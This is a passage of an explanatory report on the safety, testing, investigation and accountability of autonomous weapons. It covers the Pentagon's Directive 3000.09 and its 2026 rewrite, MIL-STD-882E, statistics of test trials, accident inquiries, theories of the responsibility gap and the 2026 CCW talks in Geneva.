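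Each limit depends on an accurate measurement. An area limit fails if an enemy's false satellite signals cause the drone to miscalculate its position. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, explains that machines are easier to deceive this way than people because they lack the common sense to recognize faulty data. A timer is the hardest limit to defeat from a distance because it needs no outside signal. It also tolerates small clock errors, since even the Patriot's faulty clock at Dhahran would have been accurate enough to end a ten-minute search.

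Designers also have to choose when the timer starts. In Just Security's example of a tank formation that scatters before a drone swarm arrives, a time limit counted from launch could still permit the attack. A limit counted from the scouts' last sighting would be more useful because it restricts how old the information can be.

### When jamming cuts the radio link

Much of the military case for autonomous weapons is that they could keep working where an enemy disrupts communications, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains. An enemy can use a jammer to stop a drone that aborts whenever it loses contact, but if the drone is designed to continue, no one can correct its mistakes once it is jammed.

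One compromise is to let the drone finish an attack on a target that an operator has already selected. According to Just Security, early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing their data link. This is much less risky than letting the drone search for new targets, although an ambulance could still pull up beside the target after the link fails.

Another option is permission that expires unless it is renewed, much as a train stops unless the driver keeps holding down a handle. An operator might have to renew the drone's authority to attack every five minutes. Under the assumptions above, a drone that lost contact just after a renewal would make an average of 0.008 mistakes before its authority ran out. However, an enemy can stop the drone from attacking by jamming it for more than five minutes.

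The directive does not require either method. A weapon whose communications are jammed cannot receive instructions, but it may continue if it can still complete the engagement within its limits.

### How MIL-STD-882 grades risk

The directive does require designers to follow Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety. Engineers list the ways a system could cause harm and grade each one by severity and probability. "Catastrophic" covers a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. The lower severity grades are "critical," "marginal" and "negligible." The table combines severity and probability, using the standard's example figures for probability over the life of an item.

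| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (at least 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in 1 million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

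The higher the risk, the more senior the official who must accept it. The probability grades are coarse, since "remote" spans a factor of 1,000. The grade also depends on whether engineers assess one weapon or the whole fleet. If each drone has a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing a friendly soldier, the probability per drone is "remote", but a fleet of 1,000 has a 39 percent chance of killing at least one if the failures are independent.

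Engineers can rarely estimate how often software will fail, so the standard classifies software by control category instead of probability. The five categories reflect how much the software can do before someone or something else can step in.

| Category | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware with no chance for anyone to prevent an accident | A drone out of contact that selects and attacks targets |
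| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information that demands immediate action | A defensive gun that an operator can stop |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that take effect only with a separate, independent action | A missile that also needs a captain's key |
| 4. Influential | Informs people's decisions without requiring them to act | Software that plans flight routes |
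| 5. No safety impact | Has no bearing on safety | Software that prints a duty roster |

The standard defines "semi-autonomous" differently from the directive, and its category includes many human-supervised weapons. If an accident could be catastrophic, software in categories 1 and 2 gets the strictest treatment. Engineers must analyze its requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. For category 3 software, they may skip the code analysis.

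The category therefore depends on whether the operator is really an independent safeguard. For the Patriot's classification software, category 2 would have been more accurate than category 3. A designer could have chosen category 3 because a soldier had to authorize each launch in semi-automatic mode, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no information except the computer's. Analyzing code is also less useful for software trained on images, because engineers cannot read what it has learned.

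### Finding unsafe commands without a broken part

A list of component failures leaves out accidents in which every component works. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis to find how such accidents could happen. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. They then consider four ways each command could be dangerous. The British inquiry into the Tornado loss contains an example of each.

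| How a command can be unsafe | The Tornado loss |
|---|---|
| Someone gives it when it causes danger | The crew fired at a friendly jet |
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | Headquarters did not order the crew to hold fire, because it had no direct link to the battery |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The crew fired before the jet's changing path could lead the computer to reclassify it |
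| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The crew's authority to fire in self-defense stayed in force while the battery lacked its links |

The next step is to ask why each command seemed right at the time. Leveson usually finds the answer in the controller's "process model", its picture of what is happening. The Patriot crew took the missing IFF reply as fresh evidence of a threat, the computer's criteria were too broad, and the planners of the return routes had overlooked the batteries.

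Each misreading of the situation suggests a requirement. The display could show the crew which evidence the computer has already taken into account. A battery that has lost its communication links could have narrower authority to fire. Planners could check whether aircraft on their return routes would meet the computer's criteria for classifying missiles.

The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, but the inquiry described no broken part in the battery. The same commands could have followed if the transponder had worked and the jet's wing had blocked its antenna. An engineer who calculated only how often transponders fail would have missed most of the remedies.

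The method does not estimate how likely any of these sequences is. It is also easier to apply after an accident, when analysts know which of several hundred possibilities to examine. Before the war, the Army knew from exercises that Patriots could target friendly aircraft, so a longer list of hazards would have helped only if officials had acted on it.

### What clean tests can prove

Suppose that a weapon attacks the wrong object with probability *p* in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a mistake is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest error rate that such a record leaves plausible, testers set this chance to 5 percent:

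(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a weapon makes no mistakes in n trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a mistake, which would take more than eight years at ten trials a day. One mistake raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials, and two raise it to about 63,000.

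A weapon that meets the standard can still fail the test. If its true error rate is one in 30,000, a third of the maximum allowed, it has only a 37 percent chance of completing 30,000 trials without an error.

Simulations are faster than live tests, and the Department of Defense wants programs to use them whenever feasible, but they contain only the conditions that programmers thought to include. An average failure rate can also hide a higher rate in some conditions. If testers spread 30,000 trials evenly over 100 combinations of weather, terrain and target, each combination gets 300. Even if no trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate for any one combination, such as tanks in snow, is one in 100.

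Any change to the software makes the result less certain. Suppose that an update has a 1 percent chance of introducing a flaw that causes one mistake in 100 encounters. On average, this adds

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or one mistake in 10,000 encounters, which is as much as the whole limit that eight years of testing established. Running the old tests again would catch some new flaws. Repeating all 30,000 trials for a monthly update would take 1,000 trials a day.

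The calculation also assumes that combat will present the same mix of conditions as the tests, and an enemy can deliberately change that mix. Suppose that a certain paint pattern makes the software mistake a friendly truck for a tank, and that the pattern appears by chance once in a million encounters. There would be only about a 3 percent chance of it appearing in the 30,000 trials. An enemy who discovered the pattern could stencil it on every parked truck within reach. Hall, then an analyst on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, acknowledged that operators were finding it increasingly hard to predict how a system would perform against an adversary who adapts.

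Testers can hire people to look for such weaknesses, like the Marines who hid from a robot's camera under a cardboard box. This finds flaws faster than random trials, but it does not produce an error rate. If the searchers find nothing, the weapon may be sound, or they may have missed a flaw.

### The rules in Directive 3000.09

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive addresses these problems mainly through procedure. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must undergo realistic tests, including against an enemy who uses countermeasures. After the first operational tests, programs must keep collecting data and check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features. Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval enters service, its developers must show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior.

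The directive sets no minimum number of trials and no maximum error rate. It leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the development of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability."

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. They check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets requires new approval. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need."

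The exemptions are broad, covering semi-autonomous weapons and human-supervised weapons that target equipment, such as incoming missiles, to defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. They would probably have covered the Patriots of 2003 and the missiles that the USS Gettysburg fired in 2024, if those weapons had been new. Exempt weapons still have to pass the tests, but the strictest review applies only to a class of weapon with almost no public record of failure.

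The directive also does not require a person to approve every attack. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which the Congressional Research Service distinguishes from manual control. The Service adds that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. A defense official described the policy differently in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop."

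### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, President Trump allowed 90 days for a rewrite of the directive, and that period ended on September 3. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which set the deadline, also requires a yearly review. CSIS notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The last rewrite, in 2023, added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense.

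The memorandum does not list the changes the president wants. It tells agencies to speed up their use of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," but it also requires rigorous testing and systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Read strictly, this definition would exclude a drone that attacks while jamming prevents anyone from monitoring it, although autonomy is most attractive to armed forces when communications are jammed.

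The administration argues that earlier bureaucracy slowed the adoption of autonomous technology while competitors developed it with little regard for human oversight. It also expects AI to make attacks more precise and reduce harm to civilians. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, announcing an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, said the lesson of the war in Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He wants soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs to improve weapons together in short cycles. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology could be out of date within six months.

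The argument for adapting quickly has some force, because people also die when corrections are slow. The repaired Patriot software reached Dhahran one day too late. But faster update cycles leave less time to test each version, and the memorandum does not explain how programs should make up for that.

In a June 12 letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat and Marine veteran, objected that a 90-day deadline might not leave time to analyze how changes would affect American troops. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He asked Hegseth to explain by June 26 how the new rules would prevent such incidents, whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in their territory, and who was responsible for reducing civilian harm. About a week after sending the letter, Gallego told NOTUS he had not heard back.

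Whether his warning proves right depends on what the Pentagon changes, since the memorandum does not order it to weaken any test. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. They do have a strong interest in weapons that work, but that does not mean they have the same interest in avoiding false alarms, as the Army's preference for firing quickly showed in 2003.

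The Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The directive relies on this office to set standards for realistic tests and to judge whether weapons meet them.

A Senate committee approved a bill in June that would write the existing review process into law. The bill would also require that operators be able to end an attack and that weapons have fail-safe mechanisms allowing manual control. Manual control would not help if the radio link were jammed, so the weapon would still need a safe response of its own. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang was unsure whether the Senate text would pass Congress.

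The Pentagon had not made a new version of the directive public by December 5, 2026, three months after the deadline, so it is unclear what, if anything, has changed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense secretary must notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain it. That notice goes only to the committees, so the Pentagon could have revised the directive without announcing it publicly.

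Work on the new Autonomous Warfare Command has continued. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memo sets October 1, 2027, as the date for the command to begin initial operations. According to the memo, if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary is expected to delegate the powers he already has.

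## Investigating failures and deciding who is responsible

Testing will miss some flaws, so armed forces will have to investigate autonomous weapons that have already killed the wrong people. Investigators can try to prevent similar failures or to decide who should be held responsible. These aims conflict, because witnesses who fear punishment have a reason to keep quiet.

### Who investigates and who sees the result

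Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international civil aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Investigators should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within a year if possible. American law also prevents lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages.

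After a serious accident, the US Air Force commonly holds two inquiries. A safety board goes first and can promise confidentiality to witnesses, including the manufacturer's engineers. The Air Force may not use statements made under that promise to punish anyone. A second board then writes a report that lawyers, commanders and the public can use. It receives the first board's physical evidence and data, but not the confidential statements.

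| Inquiry | Main purpose | Who normally sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation investigation | Prevent another accident | Everyone |
| Military safety board | Prevent another accident | Safety staff and the commanders concerned |
| Command investigation | Establish the facts and recommend changes or discipline | The chain of command, and the public if officials release an edited version |
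| Criminal investigation | Decide whether to prosecute | Prosecutors and defense lawyers, and the public if there is a trial |

Confidentiality can save lives if an engineer admits a flaw to a safety board and the armed force corrects it. But allied pilots who fly near the same weapon may never learn of the danger.

A command investigation has a different weakness, because the officer who orders it may lead the organization at fault. After Patriots shot down the F/A-18 in 2003, General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, asked for a review of the findings. The Washington Post reports that the review contributed to a delay of more than 20 months, and that his spokeswoman did not know its outcome. Central Command then released only a summary, which did not explain how the operators mistook a jet for a much faster missile.

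The NTSB also took 20 months to finish its report on the Uber crash, but it published preliminary findings after about two months, and its final report included the software's changing classifications of the pedestrian. The delay in the Patriot case was therefore less unusual than how little the public eventually learned.

The Navy released much more about the USS Gettysburg's attack on two F/A-18s in 2024, but it withheld the names and punishments. According to TWZ, a senior officer told reporters that the Navy had held the operators accountable and added, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world." Withholding the names does little harm, since the lessons rarely depend on who was on watch. But without knowing the punishments, outsiders cannot tell whether the Navy also held anyone responsible for the faulty IFF software.

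Criminal inquiries rarely end in a conviction. After fighters shot down two Black Hawks in 1994, the only officer to stand trial was a controller from the E-3 radar aircraft, and a court-martial acquitted him. Prosecutors had given immunity to the lead fighter pilot, one of the people most directly involved, to obtain his testimony.

### The evidence an investigator would need

An investigator of an autonomous weapon would need to reconstruct both what the machine did and what people had told it to do.

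| Evidence | Question it can answer | Common obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data from the last minutes | What could the weapon detect? | The explosion destroys the only copy |
| Software version, settings and decision log | How did the software classify the object, and which rule allowed the attack? | A later update overwrites the version used |
| Training data and test results | Had the software learned a misleading pattern? | The manufacturer treats them as trade secrets |
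| Orders and mission plan | Which targets, area and period did commanders allow? | Officers gave the orders by voice, or the plan is secret |
| Operators' actions and displays | What did people know, and could they have stopped the attack? | Nobody recorded the screens, and memories change |

An airliner's flight recorder survives a crash because it has an armored case. The whole unit weighs several kilograms, too much for many small drones. A drone could instead transmit a short record before it attacks. The time, its position, the software's label and score, and the version number would fit into about 100 bytes, and a small picture of the target into about 10,000 bytes. Over a slow radio link that carries 10,000 bits per second, these would take

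100 × 8 / 10,000 = 0.08 seconds

10,000 × 8 / 10,000 = 8 seconds.

A drone that dives for six seconds would therefore have to send the picture before the dive. Effective jamming would block the transmission, and transmitting might reveal the drone's position. The launch crew can avoid part of this problem by storing a copy of the software, settings and permitted search area before takeoff, so that these files survive even if the drone is lost.

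If an enemy captures the wreckage, it has the camera and computer, while the weapon's owner has the orders and training data. Ukrainian investigators were in this position with the Russian drones they recovered in Zaporizhzhia. Each side has a motive to publish only the evidence that helps its case.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that nobody can verify what a jammed drone saw or targeted, even after the strike. This is true of many drones that explode while out of contact, but not of all jammed drones, because one that fails to explode may still hold its pictures and software.

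### Investigating a model that nobody can read

Even if a weapon's computer is intact, investigators cannot tell from a trained image classifier's numerical settings why it produced a particular label. They can still learn a great deal by experiment. Suppose a drone labeled a car parked under a gas station's canopy as a propane tank and dived at it, and its last pictures survived. Investigators could run those pictures through the same software version to check whether it repeated the error. They could then erase the canopy from the pictures and run the software again to see whether the label changed.

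If the label changed to "car," the canopy had affected the decision. The investigators could then search the training pictures for canopies. If nearly every picture with a canopy also contained a tank, they would have found a cause that engineers can correct and might have prevented. They still couldn't read the software's internal calculations, but they could explain this error well enough to act on it.

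The method is much weaker without the original pictures. Investigators could photograph the site later and test the software on those images, but the light and the parked cars would have changed. They would learn how often the software makes such a mistake, but they would not learn whether it made one that day.

Engineers also use "saliency maps," which highlight the parts of a picture that seem to have influenced the software, but these can mislead. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned settings with random ones, and some methods still produced similar-looking maps. A map from one of those methods might highlight the outline of a car regardless of what the software had learned. Erasing an object from the picture and running the software again gives more direct evidence of whether that object influenced the result.

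### Finding the attacker and finding the cause

Investigators can trace a weapon to a military unit without learning who fired it or why. In July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. The Dutch Safety Board, which did not assign blame, concluded that the weapon was a Buk, a Soviet-designed air defense missile. A separate criminal investigation traced the launcher to a Russian brigade, and in 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence. The judges thought it likely that the crew had meant to hit a Ukrainian military aircraft, but the criminal investigators said in 2023 that they could not establish who had fired the missile or why.

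The same could happen with an autonomous weapon. Investigators may be able to work out which army launched it from serial numbers, the flight path and the design of the recovered parts, but only the software and sensor data can show why it selected its target. Knowing who launched it may be enough for victims to claim compensation from a state, but engineers need to know the cause to prevent a similar attack.

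### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that for some deaths, even a complete investigation would not find anyone who could fairly be blamed. He considered three candidates. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could make mistakes, and if it learns from experience, they can't predict all of its choices. The commander who sends it can't control those choices. The machine makes the choices, but it can't suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless.

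Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act with some independence but are not fully responsible for what they do. He thought that fighting a just war requires someone to be answerable for the people killed. Since nobody would be answerable for deaths caused by autonomous weapons, he concluded that using them would be unethical.

Michael Schmitt, an international lawyer, replied in 2013 that people still decide how to program a weapon and when to use it, and they remain responsible for those decisions. Commanders often take responsibility for risks they cannot fully control. An artillery officer does not choose where each fragment lands, but can still be at fault for firing near a school. Schmitt's answer works well when the commander knew, or should have known, that the weapon was likely to fail, but less well when the software passed every test and then failed in a way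 nobody had reason to expect.

The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller addressed that case in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). Engineers design a bridge to meet an agreed level of risk, and if it meets that level and still collapses, there may be nobody to blame. Simpson and Müller argue that the same can hold for a weapon. Officials are at fault if they accept too high a risk, and manufacturers are at fault if their weapons exceed the agreed level. Any remaining deaths may be nobody's fault.

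Their argument is persuasive, but it works only if someone has set a reasonable limit. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets no maximum error rate, so a manufacturer could not defend itself by showing that its weapon had met one. People on the ground have also never agreed to the risk, whereas drivers get some benefit from the bridge.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a senior official could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Victims would then know whom to hold responsible, and the official might be more careful. This would not satisfy Sparrow, because agreeing to be punished does not make a person deserve it.

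### The operator as a moral crumple zone

Sparrow worried that nobody would be responsible, while the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that the wrong person would be held responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest operator may take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

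The Uber crash in Arizona fits much of this description. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Uber's design choices and weak supervision contributed to the crash, but the driver was also partly at fault because she was distracted.

The Gettysburg inquiry is a closer comparison for a weapon. Investigators held the captain responsible for a decision that was "neither responsible nor prudent," even though the IFF fault also affected other ships. They acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had limited his choices. It is reasonable to expect a captain to find and guard against such faults, provided that investigators expect as much of the officials who bought and maintained the software.

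Blame does not always fall on the operator. Central Command decided that nobody deserved discipline for the F/A-18 lost in 2003, and the pilot's father, an Air Force veteran, did not want the soldiers punished. Elish describes who is likely to be blamed when an organization looks for a culprit, which not every organization does.

### Command and criminal responsibility

"Command responsibility" has two meanings. In military practice, a navy may hold a captain accountable for nearly everything that happens on the ship. In international criminal law, commanders are liable if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. An autonomous drone cannot commit a crime, so the criminal doctrine does not easily apply when a drone attacks civilians by mistake. Prosecutors would probably have to treat the commander's own decision to launch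 it as the crime.

Prosecutors would then have to prove the commander's state of mind. The International Criminal Court's statute generally requires that the accused meant to cause the harm or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. Knowing only that a drone had a 1 percent chance of attacking a civilian car would probably not meet that standard. Some other courts accept recklessness for certain war crimes, which would make a conviction easier.

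Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks this leaves a gap and uses the attack in Zaporizhzhia as an example. He writes that the drone's operators selected a category of target rather than a victim, so it is unclear who intended the three deaths. His example is weaker than his general point because the operators reportedly also selected the gas station. A court could ask whether the station was a lawful target without knowing how the drone's software worked. If it was not, the people who chose it could be guilty whether a pilot or a computer steered the drone. The gap is more serious when commanders send a drone against a lawful target and the drone attacks something else.

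### What happened when victims' families went to court

A state is responsible under international law for the conduct of its armed forces, including their use of machines. But a claimant normally has to show that the state broke a rule, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake counts as a breach. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989 over Iran Air Flight 655. The two governments settled in 1996, before the court ruled.

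The victims' families received $61.8 million, with $300,000 for each of the Iranian dead who had earned wages and $150,000 for each of the others. No court decided whether the United States had broken the law.

Relatives had also sued in the United States, accusing the Navy of negligence and the companies that built Aegis of designing a defective system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both claims. Congress allows people to sue the government for negligence but excludes claims that arise from "combatant activities" in time of war. The judges applied this exclusion although Congress had not declared war. They wrote that it made no difference whether the Navy had hit the airliner deliberately or by mistake, or whether its missiles were smart or dumb. They rejected the claim against the manufacturers because they held that nobody owes reasonable care to the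 people a military directs force against in combat.

The family of Nathan White, the pilot killed in the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, sued Raytheon over the design of the Patriot. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows it to withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, and a federal judge in Massachusetts dismissed the case in 2008. The family could not successfully sue the military because the Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *Feres v. United States* bars suits over injuries suffered in the course of military service.

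| Form of responsibility | Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | F/A-18 over Iraq, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline by superiors | No punishment | No punishment |
| Criminal | No prosecution | No prosecution |
| State | Payment without admission of liability | Suit barred because the victim was in the service |
| Manufacturer | Suit barred because of combat | Suit dismissed because of secrecy |

Neither weapon was beyond human control in Sparrow's sense, yet nobody was legally liable in either case because of immunity and secrecy. Making weapons more autonomous would not remove either obstacle, so the responsibility gap Sparrow describes would add to an existing accountability problem.

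American manufacturers have a further defense under *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). A company can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. It is unclear how courts would apply this to software that learns from examples, because the government might specify an acceptable error rate, but nobody specifies each pattern the software learns.

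### Crootof's proposal for liability without fault

In *War Torts* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that states should be liable for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons, even if no person acted intentionally or recklessly. A tort is a wrong for which a court can order compensation without convicting anyone of a crime. The Space Liability Convention of 1972 is a precedent. It makes a state pay for damage its spacecraft cause on the ground, even if no one proves negligence. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars.

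A rule that compensates victims without requiring them to prove fault would be useful when the weapon has destroyed the evidence. Suppose a state's drones make 100 mistaken attacks, each causing $1 million of harm, and investigators can identify the state in 80 cases but prove negligence in only ten. The state would pay $10 million if victims had to prove fault and $80 million if they did not. If spending $30 million on better software would prevent half of all these attacks, the state would save $5 million in compensation under a rule requiring proof of fault and $40 million under a rule without that requirement. The software would therefore be worth its cost to the state only if victims did not have to prove fault.

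If the rule applied only to autonomous weapons, it could encourage states to use weapons that harm more civilians. Suppose that autonomous weapons caused half as much civilian harm as piloted ones, but the state had to pay for 80 percent of that harm and only 10 percent of the harm from piloted weapons. The state would pay $10 million for every $100 million of harm from piloted weapons. Using autonomous weapons instead would reduce the harm to $50 million but raise the state's payment to $40 million. Crootof avoided much of this problem in a 2022 article by arguing for compensation for civilian harm from war more generally.

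A state that does not recognize a court could still refuse to pay. Compensation between states would also do little for soldiers killed by their own side, who make up many of the victims in the best-documented failures. Crootof's proposal is therefore better suited to attacks on foreign civilians than to friendly fire.

### The accountability rules drafted in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed some of these problems under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that includes the protocol on mines. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), stated that responsibility cannot pass to machines. It required states to ensure that individuals remain accountable within a chain of command, and recommended understandable controls, written guidance and training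 to support this.

The draft also required "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that might involve violations of the law of war. "Internal" means each armed force would investigate itself, with no duty to publish the result. Most friendly fire would fall outside the clause because an accidental attack on one's own troops usually doesn't violate the law of war.

By the summer of 2026 the draft also required that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported these requirements in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) as a way to put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

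Delegates disagreed in early September about the terms of a proposed duty to investigate, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Russia objected that the terms were unclear, though it offered to help define them. It also asked the group to delete the whole duty, which it regarded as interference in states' internal affairs. Pakistan answered that the clause left each state free to choose its own procedure, and that investigators could not establish accountability unless the weapons were traceable and explainable.

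In another United Nations transcript, Ukraine defended the duty to investigate as part of customary law. Britain explained that "traceable" usually means people can reconstruct a system's history, its data and the logic behind its outputs. It suggested referring only to explainability because the two ideas are closely related. But the distinction matters to investigators, who can repeat a decision if the software and pictures survive, even when nobody can explain the model in general. A general explanation would not show what the model detected on a particular day.

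The experts adopted their report early on September 5. The final version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch blames changes demanded by certain states, including Russia and the United States. The chair later told states that the report still contained measures on responsibility and accountability, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Another United Nations transcript shows that, in the final hours of the experts' talks, Turkey had said for the record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Source code and training data are two of the things an outside investigator would most need.

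### The decision of November 2026

The treaty's 128 member states met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Most wanted to negotiate a binding agreement, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. But the conference works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the proposal weakened during the last night. By about 2 a.m. on November 21, the text no longer promised a binding treaty but still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate," and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

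The states agreed that the expert group would draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. According to Jurist, a legal news site, they will decide only afterward whether it should be binding. The United States had favored voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward," while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

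Existing law still applies to these weapons, but the decision created no new duty to record what a weapon detected, preserve its software or compensate its victims. The experts could propose such duties by 2028, but they will again need consensus, and Russia has already objected to a clause that would have let each state run its own investigations.
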